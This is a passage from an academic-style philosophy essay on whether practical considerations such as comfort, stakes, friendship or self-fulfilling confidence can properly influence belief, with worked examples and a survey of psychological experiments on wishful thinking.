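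James thought wishes should count only when the evidence gives no further guidance about what to believe. But it is hard to say when that happens, since even inconclusive evidence supports some credence.

### Equal treatment

Rinard (2017), in *No Exception for Belief*, drops James's restrictions. She imagines a birthday present consisting of a book about happiness and a machine with three buttons. According to the book, time in nature, music and belief in an afterlife all go with being happy. One button would take you to a rainforest, another would play a favourite CD, and the third would make you believe in an afterlife, although your evidence is strongly against it. Most people would say that pressing the first two buttons could put you in perfectly rational states. Rinard asks why the third should be different. Her argument can be set out as follows:

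1. Some general practical principle determines whether it is rational to be in ordinary states, such as wearing a raincoat or belonging to a professional association. It might be that a state is rational if no alternative has a higher expected value.
2. A theory that applies one principle to every state is simpler than a theory that makes an exception for belief, so the exception needs a justification.
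3. The close connection between rational belief and evidence does not justify it. True beliefs are usually useful, so a practical principle would usually recommend following the evidence anyway.
4. Facts about control, about what people can base beliefs on, and about transparency do not justify it either.
5. So the same principle determines whether a belief is rational.

Rinard takes no position on which principle premise 1 should contain. She illustrates premise 3 with a singer who always sings on key. Singing on key is nearly always rational, but not when a tyrant threatens to torture the singer unless she sings off key. Rinard thinks the same is true of following the evidence. Her example is a gravely ill patient who is more likely to survive if she believes she will recover. If evidentialism is true, it seems that this patient should be less hopeful than is good for her.

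On control, Rinard replies that nobody can join an association just by willing it. People join by filling in forms, and the machine would make changing a belief just as easy. If only voluntary states can be rational or irrational, then most actual beliefs are neither, but the same would be true of listening to music for someone who could not choose what was played. On transparency, she says that a person with the machine might know that there is no afterlife and still ask whether she should believe in one. Anyone who insists that knowing this settles what she should believe is assuming that evidentialism is true. Against Kelly's claim about what people can base beliefs on, she cites the philosopher Roger White, who reports that as a young child he chose to believe there were no monsters under his bed because it would make his life easier.

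None of this makes every wishful belief rational. Rinard says she wishes she would sprout wings if she jumped off her roof, but that believing it would be disastrous. She does accept that a belief may be rational if a person wants it purely for its own sake and nothing else is at stake. She also accepts that it would be rational to believe a contradiction if this brought everyone a life of bliss.

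Premise 2 is the easiest to resist. *Evidentialism doesn't make an exception for belief* (2021) argues that evidentialism is part of a unified account that doesn't single out belief. Kelly's remarks about fear and regret support this view. If fear is judged by danger and belief by evidence, then belief is one of many attitudes with their own standards, while wearing a raincoat is not an attitude. Rinard is willing to extend her principle to emotions, and says that people should sometimes avoid anger at a real injustice if it would only make matters worse. Both sides can therefore claim to treat like cases alike, and appealing to simplicity doesn't settle which cases are alike.

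In *Equal Treatment for Belief*, Rinard calls the dispute a stalemate and does not claim to have an argument that should persuade a committed evidentialist. She says that moving from evidentialism to her view, as she once did, may take something like a gestalt shift.

### Is it only a reason to cause the belief?

An evidentialist can say that the gravely ill patient should take a pill that would make her believe she will recover, but should not believe that she will recover. Rinard objects that nobody could follow both pieces of advice, since the pill produces the belief. Her objection relies on the principle that if a person ought to do one thing and ought to do another, she ought to do both. Some philosophers reject that principle because of cases like that of someone who has promised one friend to attend a party and another friend to stay away. Rinard thinks such a person ought to break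 one of the promises. She adds that advice nobody can follow is not much use to someone trying to decide.

The evidentialist might instead say that the patient should *try* to believe, since she can try and fail. Rinard answers with an example of two mines, each with hundreds of trapped miners. A billionaire will rescue the miners in a mine only if their captain believes that the number of stars is even, and neither captain has any evidence about it. Both captains try. Captain Merriweather succeeds and his miners live, while Captain Bellwether fails and his miners die. On the evidentialist view, Bellwether did everything he should have, since he tried to believe and did not believe, while Merriweather did something he should not have done when he came to believe.

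An evidentialist can admire Merriweather for saving his miners and still say that his belief about the stars is unfounded. The example is a problem only for those who claim that "he should not believe it" is advice about what to do, all things considered. An evidentialist who gives up that claim can describe both captains accurately, but she concedes that evidence does not always settle what a person should believe in the sense that matters when lives are at stake.

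Stephanie Leary's *In Defense of Practical Reasons for Belief* (2016) argues that those who accept practical reasons for action but not for belief must explain the difference. They might say that truth is the standard of correctness for belief but not for action. Leary replies that they must still explain why that standard should exclude practical reasons. They might also say that practical considerations cannot motivate belief, which she thinks is false.

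In her notes, Leary discusses Scully, who has two reasons to believe that a suspect is not human, an old case report and a new test result. Because Scully sees the report as a reason, she responds more strongly to the test. If practical considerations can work in this way too, they can help to motivate a belief without replacing the evidence for it. This is more plausible than the idea that people simply choose their beliefs. Leary leaves open whether practical considerations could ever motivate a belief alone, outside conscious deliberation. *Believing for Practical Reasons* (2019) notes that earlier pragmatist replies assume that people can believe things without evidence, which an evidentialist may deny.

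But someone who responds more strongly to favourable evidence because believing would benefit them also fits the description of motivated reasoning. A consideration can motivate a belief without being a good reason for it. Leary's argument removes one ground for excluding practical reasons, so their opponents need a better one.

### Evidence as the rules of a practice

Maguire and Woods (2020), in *The Game of Belief*, try to keep what is plausible on both sides. Suppose you are playing chess with a friend and your best move is to advance a knight, but a passer-by threatens to punch you on the nose if you do. A chess program can score the move, but the score doesn't take the punch into account. To decide whether to make the move, you have to consider how much it would improve your chances of winning and how much winning matters. You would probably take the punch in a world championship but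 not in a casual game.

They think that evidence determines which belief is *correct*, much as certain considerations determine which chess move is strong, and that a belief's usefulness doesn't affect its correctness. But on their view only practical reasons are *authoritative*, meaning that only they explain what a person "just plain ought" to believe. We usually have excellent practical reasons to hold correct beliefs, so we usually ought to follow the evidence. Someone who rightly believes against the evidence is still open to criticism, just as a teacher who gives a bad essay an A under threat is open to professional criticism.

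Jonathan Way argues that practical reasons for belief are really reasons for action, because a practical reason to believe something is also a reason to take a pill that would make you believe it, whereas evidence for it is not. Maguire and Woods reply that chess has the same feature, since the strength of a move gives you no reason to push a piece of wood across a board unless you have some practical reason to play. They concede that if a madman threatens to shoot you unless you believe something, his threat is first of all a reason to stop him, and that pulling the latch of a trapdoor may be a better way to do that than believing it.

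The view has awkward results when a true belief would be of no use to you. In Kelly's example, you are on your way to see a murder mystery film when someone lets slip that the butler did it. You now have strong evidence that he did, but believing it will only spoil the film. Maguire and Woods say that the belief is correct but deny that you ought to have it.

*Why Belief is No Game* (2021), a blog post, calls the whole approach misguided. Comparing belief to a game has at least two difficulties. A person can give up chess, but she cannot give up evidence and still work out which of her beliefs would benefit her. Also, Maguire and Woods think some kind of social acceptance probably determines which standards are in force, and a community might accept quite lax ones. In *Against the newer evidentialists*, Thorstad argues that a related view of David Christensen's may describe rational belief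 correctly without showing that there is a distinctively epistemic kind of rationality, and that Maguire and Woods's version has the opposite problem. *Practice-based Account of the Truth Norm of Belief* also appeals to a social practice, but holds that the practice gives truth real authority over belief because the practice is justified by how it contributes to knowledge and cooperation.

### Weighing comfort against evidence

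If comfort and evidence are both reasons for belief, it ought to be possible to compare them, but Maguire and Woods say that asking which is weightier seems like asking whether a balcony is longer than a minuet. Berker (2018), in *A Combinatorial Argument against Practical Reasons for Belief*, argues from this kind of difficulty that there are no practical reasons for belief. When the practical reasons for two holidays are equally strong, you may take either, but when the evidence for and against a claim is equally strong, you ought to suspend judgement rather than believe whichever side you like. Berker thinks that reasons that work so differently cannot be reasons for the same thing.

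Reisner (2008), in *The possibility of pragmatic reasons for belief*, argues against the view that only evidence can be a genuine reason for belief. In the version of his position that Maguire and Woods discuss, practical reasons and evidence never compete directly. If the practical reasons are strong enough, they alone determine what a person ought to believe, and otherwise the evidence does. Berker objects with a case where strong practical reasons count against believing a claim, none bear on disbelieving it or suspending judgement, and the evidence is evenly balanced. Reisner's rule seems to permit disbelief here, although the person plainly ought to suspend judgement. On another reading, decisive evidence adds one very heavy reason of fixed weight to the practical ones. Maguire and Woods reject this because they think evidence by itself has no authority, however strong it is.

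They propose comparing the practical value of being accurate with other practical values. Suppose you have to cut one of two wires to stop a bomb, and your evidence strongly suggests that cutting the green one would set it off. Someone offers you fifty dollars not to believe this. The money has no effect on the evidence, but it is a practical consideration, and your interest in not being blown up outweighs it.

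Berker has an objection to this kind of view too. Suppose a woman wonders whether her partner is unfaithful. Believing that he is would cost her 10 in distress, suspending judgement would cost 2, and trusting him would cost nothing. Having whichever attitude the evidence supports is worth 3 to her. These invented numbers give the following totals:

| The evidence | Believe he is unfaithful | Suspend judgement | Believe he is faithful |
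|---|---|---|---|
| Favours him | −10 | −2 | **3** |
| Is balanced | −10 | **1** | 0 |
| Is against him | −7 | −2 | **0** |

She ought to suspend judgement when the evidence is balanced, and to trust him again once it turns against him. Berker thinks that if disbelieving a claim is forbidden, more evidence for the claim should never make it permissible. Maguire and Woods reply that this principle holds for correct belief but not for what she ought to believe all things considered. The reply is consistent, but most people would call the pattern in the table denial, and Maguire and Woods have to approve of it whenever the numbers are like these. In real life the numbers would often be different, since the harm of trusting an unfaithful partner can be a good deal greater than 3.

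*An Epistemic-Practical Dilemma for Evidentialism* (2024) classes Rinard, Maguire and Woods as pure pragmatists, and Leary and Reisner as moderates, who accept both epistemic and practical reasons for belief. Moderates have to explain how to weigh the two kinds of reason against each other. Rinard largely avoids this problem because, on her view, evidence counts only through the benefits of being right. Leary raises another puzzle for moderates in *Epistemic Reasons for Action*. If there are epistemic reasons for action as well as for belief, moderates must explain why these reasons matter so much to what we ought to believe and so little to what we ought to do. If there are epistemic reasons only for belief, they have trouble explaining why.

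### How much optimism would be best

Two economists have put comfort and accuracy on a single scale. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, start from the idea that people enjoy looking forward to good things. Their model works as follows:

1. A person's happiness at any time depends partly on what she expects to happen later, so optimism makes her happier now.
2. She acts on the same beliefs that make her happy, so optimism also distorts her choices.
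3. Her well-being is her average happiness over time, calculated with the true probabilities.
4. Her *optimal expectations* are the beliefs that make this average as high as possible.

In the two-period version on Brunnermeier and Parker's slides, she makes a choice in the first period and receives the results in the second. Leaving out discounting, her well-being is

$$W = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat{E}[u] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,E[u]$$

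Here *Ê*[*u*] is the utility she expects given her beliefs, and *E*[*u*] is the utility she should expect given the true probabilities.

Consider an investor who can stake any share of her wealth on a bet that doubles the stake or loses it. The true chance of winning is 0.6. Let her utility be 100 times the natural logarithm of her final wealth, with her starting wealth as the unit. With this utility, a credence of *q* makes her stake a share of 2*q* − 1. The results are:

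| Credence in winning | Share staked | Expected utility by her own credence | Expected utility by the true chance | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.70 | 40% | 8.2 | −0.2 | 4.0 |
| 0.80 | 60% | 19.3 | −8.5 | 5.4 |
| 0.90 | 80% | 36.8 | −29.1 | 3.8 |

If her credence rises from 0.60 to 0.61, her anticipation improves by 0.43 and her real prospects worsen by only 0.02. If it rises to 0.62, the gain roughly doubles to 0.89, while the loss quadruples to 0.08. Economists call the gain *first-order*, because it grows in proportion to the bias, and the loss *second-order*, because it grows with the square of the bias. The loss starts small because her stake was already the best one, and slight changes near the best choice make hardly any difference. A little optimism therefore increases her well-being, which is highest at a credence of about 0.82. At that credence,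 though, she would stake so much that she would be better off financially not betting at all.

The result assumes that anticipation affects her happiness and that this happiness counts toward her well-being. If either assumption fails, accurate beliefs would be best. It also assumes that her choices change gradually with her beliefs. In the launch example, by contrast, the director faced a yes-or-no decision, so she incurred the whole loss of 12 as soon as her credence passed 0.375. The model leaves out disappointment, which would make optimism more harmful if bad outcomes hurt more when they come as a surprise.

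Brunnermeier and Parker also restrict what their agents can believe. A person may overestimate her lottery ticket's chance of winning, but she cannot believe that she will win without a ticket. Her beliefs must obey the rules of probability, and she must not realise that they are biased. Brunnermeier and Parker suggest that unconscious processes set the bias and that people think harder when mistakes would be serious, so optimism should be greatest where it does the least harm.

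In the model, comfort can be weighed directly against accuracy because both are measured in utility. In the two-period case, a unit of anticipation counts as much as a unit of outcome. That is a substantial assumption about welfare, and someone who cares more about how her life actually goes could reject it.

It does less well against the objection about causing belief. The investor cannot treat the table as her reason for a credence of 0.82, because to read it she must know the true chance is 0.6. If she believed that, she would stake 20%. Someone else who knew the true chance could have a reason to make her optimistic, but evidentialists would call this a reason for action.

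## Hard cases: high stakes, friendship and self-fulfilling belief

The investor's chance of winning was 0.6 whatever she believed, and nobody else was relying on her to get it right. In many other cases, a mistake may hurt other people, a friend may hope for our good opinion, or confidence may change the odds. The split *breaks* in a case if a desire properly moves someone's credence away from what the evidence supports. It *bends* if desires properly affect something close to credence, such as whether a person counts as believing a claim outright, or if they properly affect which credence a person adopts when the evidence permits more than one.

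### High stakes

Suppose a factory tests samples from a batch of medicine for poison and samples from a batch of belt buckles for flaws. After testing, each batch has the same small probability of being bad. Most people would ship the buckles and hold back the medicine. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, used a similar pair of cases to argue that ethical judgements are part of scientific method. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but no hypothesis is ever completely verified. Accepting one therefore means deciding that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. This is the problem of *inductive risk*. A statistician who chooses a significance level of 5% over 1% is deciding how much risk of one kind of error to tolerate. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to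 be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever considered the question in that form.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require value judgements, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. They should report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.97 that the batch is safe. A doctor who thinks infecting a child is 999 times as bad as protecting one is good should use the vaccine only if the credence is above 0.999. A vet inoculating a pet monkey, with a ratio of 9 to 1, needs only 0.9. The vet should therefore use the batch and the doctor should not. If the scientist reports the probability, each can make the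 right decision, but simply declaring the batch "safe" or "unsafe" would serve one of them badly.

People do not have to treat a likely claim as certain, even when an act is all or nothing. Jeffrey pointed out that a skater cannot arrange to fall only part of the way through the ice. But she can compare the pleasure of skating with the misery of a soaking, at odds of 4 to 1 that the ice will hold, without having to decide that it will hold.

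Rudner had anticipated the proposal that scientists should report only probabilities. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.97 accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 0.97, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists have no more business accepting that hypothesis than any other. This is a good reply about credences, since a person can have a credence of 0.97 without accepting any claim about it. It is less convincing about reports, because a report has to contain some figure. Jeffrey also admitted that his view needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence fixes probabilities, that it would be hard to put into practice, and that textbooks print Maxwell's equations without a probability attached. He thought these difficulties might be fatal to his view but would not save Rudner's.

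Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by generalising his assumption about the form their reports must take. Suppose an adviser has to tick either "likely" or "very likely", the boundary between them is 0.9, and her credence is close to that. Which box she should tick may well depend on which error would do more harm. But she is choosing what to tell the government, and she can keep the credence that the evidence supports.

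Some philosophers think that stakes also affect what people know or justifiably believe, a view called *pragmatic encroachment*. In an example from Jason Stanley's *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005), Hannah and Sarah drive to their bank on a Friday afternoon to pay in their wages, and find long queues. The example has two versions, and in both Hannah relies on the same memory that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks earlier. In the first, it hardly matters when they pay in the money, and Hannah seems to know that the bank will be open tomorrow. In the second, a large bill is about to fall due and their account is nearly empty. Sarah mentions that banks sometimes change their hours, and Hannah seems right to admit that she doesn't know.

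Fantl and McGrath (2002), in *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification*, defended a principle that would explain the difference. They argued that a person is justified in believing something only if it is rational for her to act as if it were true. Suppose Hannah has a credence of 0.95 that the bank will be open, and queueing is a loss of 1 to her. If missing the deadline would be a loss of 5, the expected loss from waiting until Saturday is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, and she should drive home. If it would be a loss of 200, the expected loss is 10, and she should queue. According to the principle, she is then no longer justified in believing that the bank will be open.

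Opponents of encroachment can say that Hannah knows in both versions but should queue in the second anyway, because knowledge is not always enough to act on, or that Sarah's remark made her less confident. Even if encroachment is right, it gives wishful thinking little support. Hannah wants the bank to be open on Saturday much more when the bill is due, but the higher stakes make the belief that it will be open harder to justify. Stakes could also lower the standard, when missing a truth would be worse than believing a falsehood. Either way, her credence is 0.95, so stakes blur the line between belief and decision only by affecting how high a credence has to be before it counts as belief.

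### Believing well of friends

Loyalty looks more like a wish, because it favours one answer over another. In Simon Keller's *Friendship and Belief* (2004), Eric is going to hear his friend Rebecca read her poems at a café. He has never read her poetry, and he knows that the poetry there is usually awful. Keller thinks a good friend would still be inclined to think well of her poems. Sarah Stroud's *Epistemic Partiality in Friendship* (2006) makes a similar claim about bad news. If someone tells us that a friend has behaved badly, we tend to look harder for holes in the story, think of more innocent explanations and reach a kinder conclusion than a stranger would. Stroud thinks this is part of being a good friend, and she takes seriously the possibility that the usual standards for belief are wrong.

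Some of this kindness is just good use of evidence. Suppose a colleague says that Sam stole from the office collection. Before hearing this, a stranger might put the odds that Sam did it at 1 to 9, and a friend of twenty years might put them at 1 to 99. If the accusation has a likelihood ratio of 9, the stranger's credence rises to 0.5 and the friend's only to about 0.08. Neither has reasoned badly, even though they now disagree a great deal.

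The extra scrutiny is harder to justify. The friend can reasonably spend an evening looking for an innocent explanation, but she has to allow for how hard she looked. If her chance of finding one was 95% given that Sam is innocent and 80% given that he is guilty, finding one should lower her credence in his guilt from about 0.083 to 0.071. A friend who treats the explanation as though she had found it by chance will lower her credence much further, and that extra drop is motivated reasoning.

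This leaves cases like Eric's, where the friend has no special evidence. Eric can sit near the front, listen for what is good in the poems and clap. Keller would say that Rebecca also wants him to think well of her work. But she probably doesn't want an opinion he would have formed whatever she had read out. She would learn as little from it as the patient learned from the receptionist's reassurances.

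It is still somewhat cold for a friend to defend Sam in public while privately thinking there is an even chance that he took the money. If friendship forbids this, evidentialists have to say that good friends are sometimes irrational, as Kelly said of physicists who cling to their theories. That position is uncomfortable but consistent. Pragmatists can count friendship among the benefits of a belief, but they still have to show that such benefits are reasons to believe, so the case does not undermine the split between belief and decision.

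### The climber's leap

In *The Sentiment of Rationality*, William James imagined a climber in the Alps who can escape only by a terrible leap, unlike any he has made before. He will probably manage it if he is confident, but if he doubts himself, he will hesitate, jump in despair and fall. James thought the climber would be wise to believe what he wishes, because the belief helps to make itself true.

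Suppose the climber's chance of success is 0.8 if his credence in success is at least 0.5, and 0.2 otherwise. He knows this, and he can tell what his credence is.

| His credence | His actual chance | What his evidence then supports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Staying at 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | Dropping to 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | Rising to 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | Staying at 0.8 |

If *f*(*c*) is the chance that results from a credence of *c*, that credence is accurate when *f*(*c*) = *c*. Only 0.2 and 0.8 meet this condition. His evidence rules out every other credence but doesn't favor either of these, because what it supports depends on which one he has.

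Caring about accuracy doesn't settle it either. A common measure of inaccuracy is the squared distance between a credence and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. The expected inaccuracy of the confident climber is

$$0.8 \times (1-0.8)^2 + 0.2 \times (0-0.8)^2 = 0.032 + 0.128 = 0.16$$

and the despairing climber's is also 0.16. With other numbers, accuracy can even recommend despair. If the two chances were 0.7 and 0.05, the expected inaccuracies would be 0.21 and about 0.05, so a climber who cared only about accuracy would prefer to be nearly certain of falling, and then to fall.

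The climber's wish to live is a much better way to choose. It isn't counted twice, as the director's wish was, because once the climber's credence is 0.8, his chance really is 0.8. (If his wish carried him on to 0.95, his chance would still be 0.8 and he would be overconfident.)

Two of the earlier arguments for the split also fail here. Under transparency, the climber would settle how confident to be by asking how likely he is to succeed, but he can't find that out until he has settled how confident to be. Contrary to Williams's argument, he can also remember talking himself into confidence and still regard his credence as accurate.

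He may find it hard to get there, though. If he starts at 0.4 and reasons correctly, he will drop to 0.2, and going over the evidence again will keep him at 0.2. A companion could help by telling him that he will probably make it, which will be true if he believes her.

Cases like this are probably rare, because confidence often helps too little to make more than one credence accurate. Suppose that a product's chance of success is 0.3 + 0.1*c*, where *c* is the director's credence. The only accurate credence is 1/3, the single solution to *c* = 0.3 + 0.1*c*, so she can't use her wishes to choose among accurate credences. Rinard's gravely ill patient would be like the climber only if her confidence improved her chances enough to make the confidence accurate. The patient waiting for her blood test is unlike him, since nothing she believes by Friday will change the result. The climber is a partial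 exception to the split between belief and decision, because his wish can properly select his credence, but only from those the evidence supports.

### Resolving to do something difficult

Resolutions look like the climber's leap, but even a firm resolution is often likely to fail. *Belief and Difficult Action* (Marušić 2012) describes a smoker who decides to quit. She throws away her cigarettes, tells her family she won't smoke again and moves her dinner reservation to the non-smoking section. She knows that most people who quit for good have tried several times before, and she has no reason to think she is different. Her doctor should expect her to fail. If she expects it too, Marušić argues, her decision isn't serious, and if she doesn't, she believes against the evidence. Someone who makes a wedding vow knowing the divorce rate is in a similar position, since a promise seems insincere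 unless the person making it believes she will keep it.

Marušić answers that she should believe she will succeed, provided that quitting is worth deciding on and is up to her, meaning that she could fail only by ceasing to try. Giving up smoking meets this condition, but getting into Yale Law School doesn't, because a candidate can do her best and still be turned down. The existence of God isn't up to us either, so Marušić's view doesn't support Pascal or James on religion. When something is up to us, he says, we settle whether it will happen by deciding, and the resulting belief should be judged by the standards for good decisions. He borrows from the philosopher David Velleman the idea that we can accept a claim either to reflect the truth or to create it, along with Velleman's name for beliefs of the second kind, "licensed wishful thinking".

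The name fits because Pascal's reasons were the advantages of *believing*, whereas the smoker's are usually the advantages of *quitting*, which she believes she will do. She also goes further than the climber. Suppose she has a 10% chance of quitting if she expects to fail and a 30% chance if she is sure of success. Being sure helps, but she would still be far more confident than a 30% chance warrants. If Marušić is right, the split between belief and decision fails for a large class of beliefs about our own future actions.

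Marušić's view commits him to advising the smoker not to infer that she will probably smoke again, although she knows the statistics and could easily draw that inference. He accepts the same consequence in an extreme case. He thinks that Saint Peter was right to go on believing that he wouldn't deny Christ, even after Christ foretold that he would do so three times. Marušić admits that this is uncomfortable, but argues that the alternatives are worse.

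One alternative is that the smoker should merely *accept* that she will quit. Marušić objects that acceptance can change with context, while a serious decision has to be stable, and that people can accept things that are not up to them. A host can lay a place for Caitlin, who probably won't come, but he can't sincerely promise his son that she will be there.

This shows that acceptance alone doesn't amount to a decision, but not that the smoker needs the belief. She also intends to quit, whereas the host can't intend for Caitlin to come. Marušić replies that acting as if she will quit is irrational if she thinks she will probably fail. That seems wrong. Suppose quitting is worth 100 to her, and moving the dinner reservation raises her chance of quitting from 0.20 to 0.25 but causes discomfort that she weighs at 2. The move is worth 5 − 2 = 3, and she can see this without believing that she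 will succeed. She could also tell her family that she has decided to quit and that it may take several attempts. Marušić hears a lack of resolve in such remarks, but they could equally come from someone who has thought about how to succeed.

The marriage vow is harder to explain this way. A bride who said she put the chance of staying married at 0.66 would alarm the guests. Perhaps that is because she would seem to be planning for divorce. Or perhaps a vow requires outright belief, in which case the split between belief and decision is again less strict, because practical considerations help determine how high a credence outright belief takes. Neither explanation requires her credence to depart from the evidence.

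### Feelings as evidence

A wish could also influence belief by supplying evidence. In *Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible*, Melnikoff and Strohminger (2024) argue that two groups of people with the same prior beliefs and opposite goals can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence while both follow Bayes' rule. Borghi and Shankar (2025) explain in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"* that the theory treats *affective prediction errors* as hidden signals. These errors are differences between how something feels and how the person expected it to feel.

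Suppose two law students read the same trial file. One has to argue that the defendant is guilty and the other that she is innocent, and both start with a credence of 0.5 in her guilt. Each student is unexpectedly pleased by a passage that helps his side, and treats the feeling as information with a likelihood ratio of 2 in that side's favour. The first student's credence in her guilt rises to 0.67, and the second's falls to 0.33. An observer who saw only the file would say that at least one of them had misread it, but each applied Bayes' rule correctly to the file and his feelings taken together.

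If the feelings are evidence, this case doesn't threaten the split. As with Hieronymi's propaganda candidate, a feeling can support any claim that makes the feeling more likely. But the students' feelings look like poor evidence. If a student would have been just as pleased by the opposite passages after being assigned the other side, his feeling reflects his assignment, and its likelihood ratio with respect to guilt should be 1. The students can follow Bayes' rule and still have the wrong likelihoods.

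Under Bayes' rule, a person's current credence must equal the average of the credences she expects to have later, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. So a student who knew in advance that taking the prosecution's side would move his credence to 0.67 whatever the file contained would have to disregard that effect. Feelings can systematically shift people's credences towards their goals only if people don't foresee the shift or don't allow for it. The theory may well explain how wishes influence beliefs, and why wishful thinkers feel that they are simply responding to the evidence, but it doesn't show that wishes should influence beliefs.

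### Edgar and the souls of liars

In the cases so far, the question was whether the split is true. Cian Dorr's *Non-Cognitivism and Wishful Thinking* (2002) takes something like it for granted and uses it against a theory of ethics. Non-cognitivists, in the sense Dorr has in mind, hold that to think that lying is wrong is to have a desire-like attitude, such as disapproval of lying, and not an ordinary belief about a fact. Dorr's character Edgar reasons as follows:

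1. If lying is wrong, the souls of liars will be punished in the afterlife.
2. Lying is wrong.
3. So the souls of liars will be punished in the afterlife.

Edgar accepts the first premise on reliable testimony. At first he thinks that lying isn't wrong, and has no view about what happens to liars. Then he reads some moral philosophy, accepts the second premise and draws the conclusion. This seems rational. But if non-cognitivism is true, the only thing that changed was a desire-like attitude, and that change led him to form a belief about the afterlife. In *How Not to Avoid Wishful Thinking*, Schroeder (2009) presents this as a dilemma in which non-cognitivists have to say either that Edgar's inference is irrational, which is hard to believe, or that a kind of wishful thinking is sometimes rational.

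David Enoch replies that Edgar acquires some ordinary evidence when he changes his mind, because he can now notice that he disapproves of lying. He then needs only the factual premise that if he disapproves of lying, liars will be punished. Enoch argues that whatever justifies Edgar in accepting the moral premise also justifies him in accepting a factual one. Suppose Edgar has learned from a series of cases that wrongdoers are punished. He also disapproved of what they did in each case, so he has equally good evidence that people are punished for doing things he disapproves of.

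Schroeder points out that the same reasoning would let anyone conclude that an act is wrong exactly when they disapprove of it, which is absurdly arrogant. People can also be mistaken about their own attitudes, like a man whose psychotherapist has wrongly persuaded him that he disapproves of pornography. His evidence about what is wrong will then differ from his evidence about what he disapproves of. Patterson (2023), in *Avoid Avoiding the Wishful Thinking Problem*, adds that Edgar bases his conclusion on the original argument, not on Enoch's substitute, and that his conclusion seems rational whether or not he has a substitute available.

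James Lenman looks for the missing evidence in whatever persuaded Edgar that lying is wrong. He imagines a man who believes that he never breaks the Ten Commandments, and that breaking them is wrong and nothing else is. The man learns that lustful looks break them, decides that such looks are wrong and infers that he never gives any. His factual beliefs already supported that conclusion without the moral step. Patterson objects that the man still bases his belief partly on the moral step, so the wishful thinking is only reduced. Philosophers also disagree about whether Dorr's problem depends on the older Frege-Geach problem, which is to explain how moral sentences can appear in valid arguments if they don't express ordinary beliefs. Guan argues in *The Wishful Thinking Problem for Non-cognitivism* that it does. Schroeder thinks the two are distinct, because Dorr's problem is about when a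 belief is justified, and a person can make a valid inference without being justified in drawing its conclusion.

Edgar's reasoning doesn't fit the usual definition of wishful thinking, however, because his belief that liars will be punished doesn't come from wanting them to be. He may be a habitual liar who dreads the conclusion. To show that Edgar's inference is irrational, Dorr needs a stronger principle than the split. Patterson quotes one from Dorr's paper, which says that a belief that was irrational for someone can become rational only if their evidence or cognitive states change. The arguments for the split don't establish this principle. Transparency, for example, doesn't rule out Edgar's inference, because given his first premise, the wrongness of lying is obviously relevant to what happens to liars.

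A non-cognitivist can therefore keep the split for wishes and reject the stronger principle, but then has to explain why disapproval can support a belief about the afterlife when longing can't. She could also adopt a hybrid theory, in which a moral judgement includes both an ordinary belief and the desire-like attitude. Someone who finds the stronger principle obvious will conclude that Edgar's judgement about lying was a belief all along. The split still holds, but it can't refute non-cognitivism by itself.

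## Experiments on whether people's wishes change belief or only choice

Wishes may change people's credences even if they shouldn't, and everyday evidence doesn't settle whether they do. Before the American presidential election of 1932, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. Krizan and Windschitl (2007) cite these figures in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* but warn against treating them as proof of wishful thinking. What voters had heard about a candidate may have shaped both their support and their forecast, and some may have come to prefer the candidate they expected to win. To isolate the effect of a wish, an experimenter has to create the wish and then compare people who are otherwise alike.

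Most people expect wishes to affect belief. In *So good it has to be true*, Hawthorne-Madell and Goodman asked 110 people about Josh, a stick figure watching a marble fall through a board of pegs into one of two bins. On average, they expected him to rate a bin's chances about 6 percentage points higher if the marble landing there would win him money, and about 5 points lower if it would cost him money. In a second experiment, people learned more from a football fan's forecast when he predicted a result he did not want. But these experiments measure what people think about other people's beliefs. The participants may be mistaking what someone says or bets for what he believes.

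### The marked-card task

In 1951, a psychologist named Marks ran what is now the standard experiment. She showed children packs of cards and told them what share of each pack had pictures. Drawing a picture won the child a point with some packs and lost a point with others. Before each draw, Marks asked what the child really believed would happen. When one card in ten was a picture, almost half of the children expected to draw one if it would win a point, and none did if it would lose a point. Two years later, Irwin tried the task on undergraduates and found a much smaller gap. Across all the packs, 61% expected a marked card when it would win points and 48% when it would lose them.

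Another psychologist, Rotter, soon objected that the children had no need to keep their expectations apart from their wishes. The prize might therefore make them more likely to *say* they expected the card without making them expect it more strongly.

Krizan and Windschitl collected the experiments in which researchers had varied how desirable an outcome was and participants had no control over it. They found only 17 reports. Their meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies and gives larger ones more weight, produced three estimates:

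| What people gave | Kind of event | Samples | People | Effect of the wish (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no prediction | Games of chance | 12 | 841 | Odds ratio 2.26 (1.89 to 2.71) |
| A probability or level of confidence | Games of chance | 9 | 286 | 0.01 standard deviations (−0.10 to 0.12) |
| A probability | Contests | 5 | 409 | 0.20 standard deviations (0.08 to 0.31) |

The odds ratio compares the odds that people predict a card when they want it with the odds that they predict it when they don't. If they predicted an unwanted card half of the time, an odds ratio of 2.26 would mean that they predicted a wanted one about 69% of the time. On the same scale, the effect on probabilities and confidence in games of chance was 1.01, which is almost exactly no effect. (The first estimate omits Marks's own result, which was far larger than the rest and the only one from children.)

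If Rotter was right, asking or paying people to be accurate should have reduced the effect of wishes on predictions. The odds ratio was only slightly lower in experiments with such incentives (2.09) than in those without (2.31), although the comparison rests on few studies.

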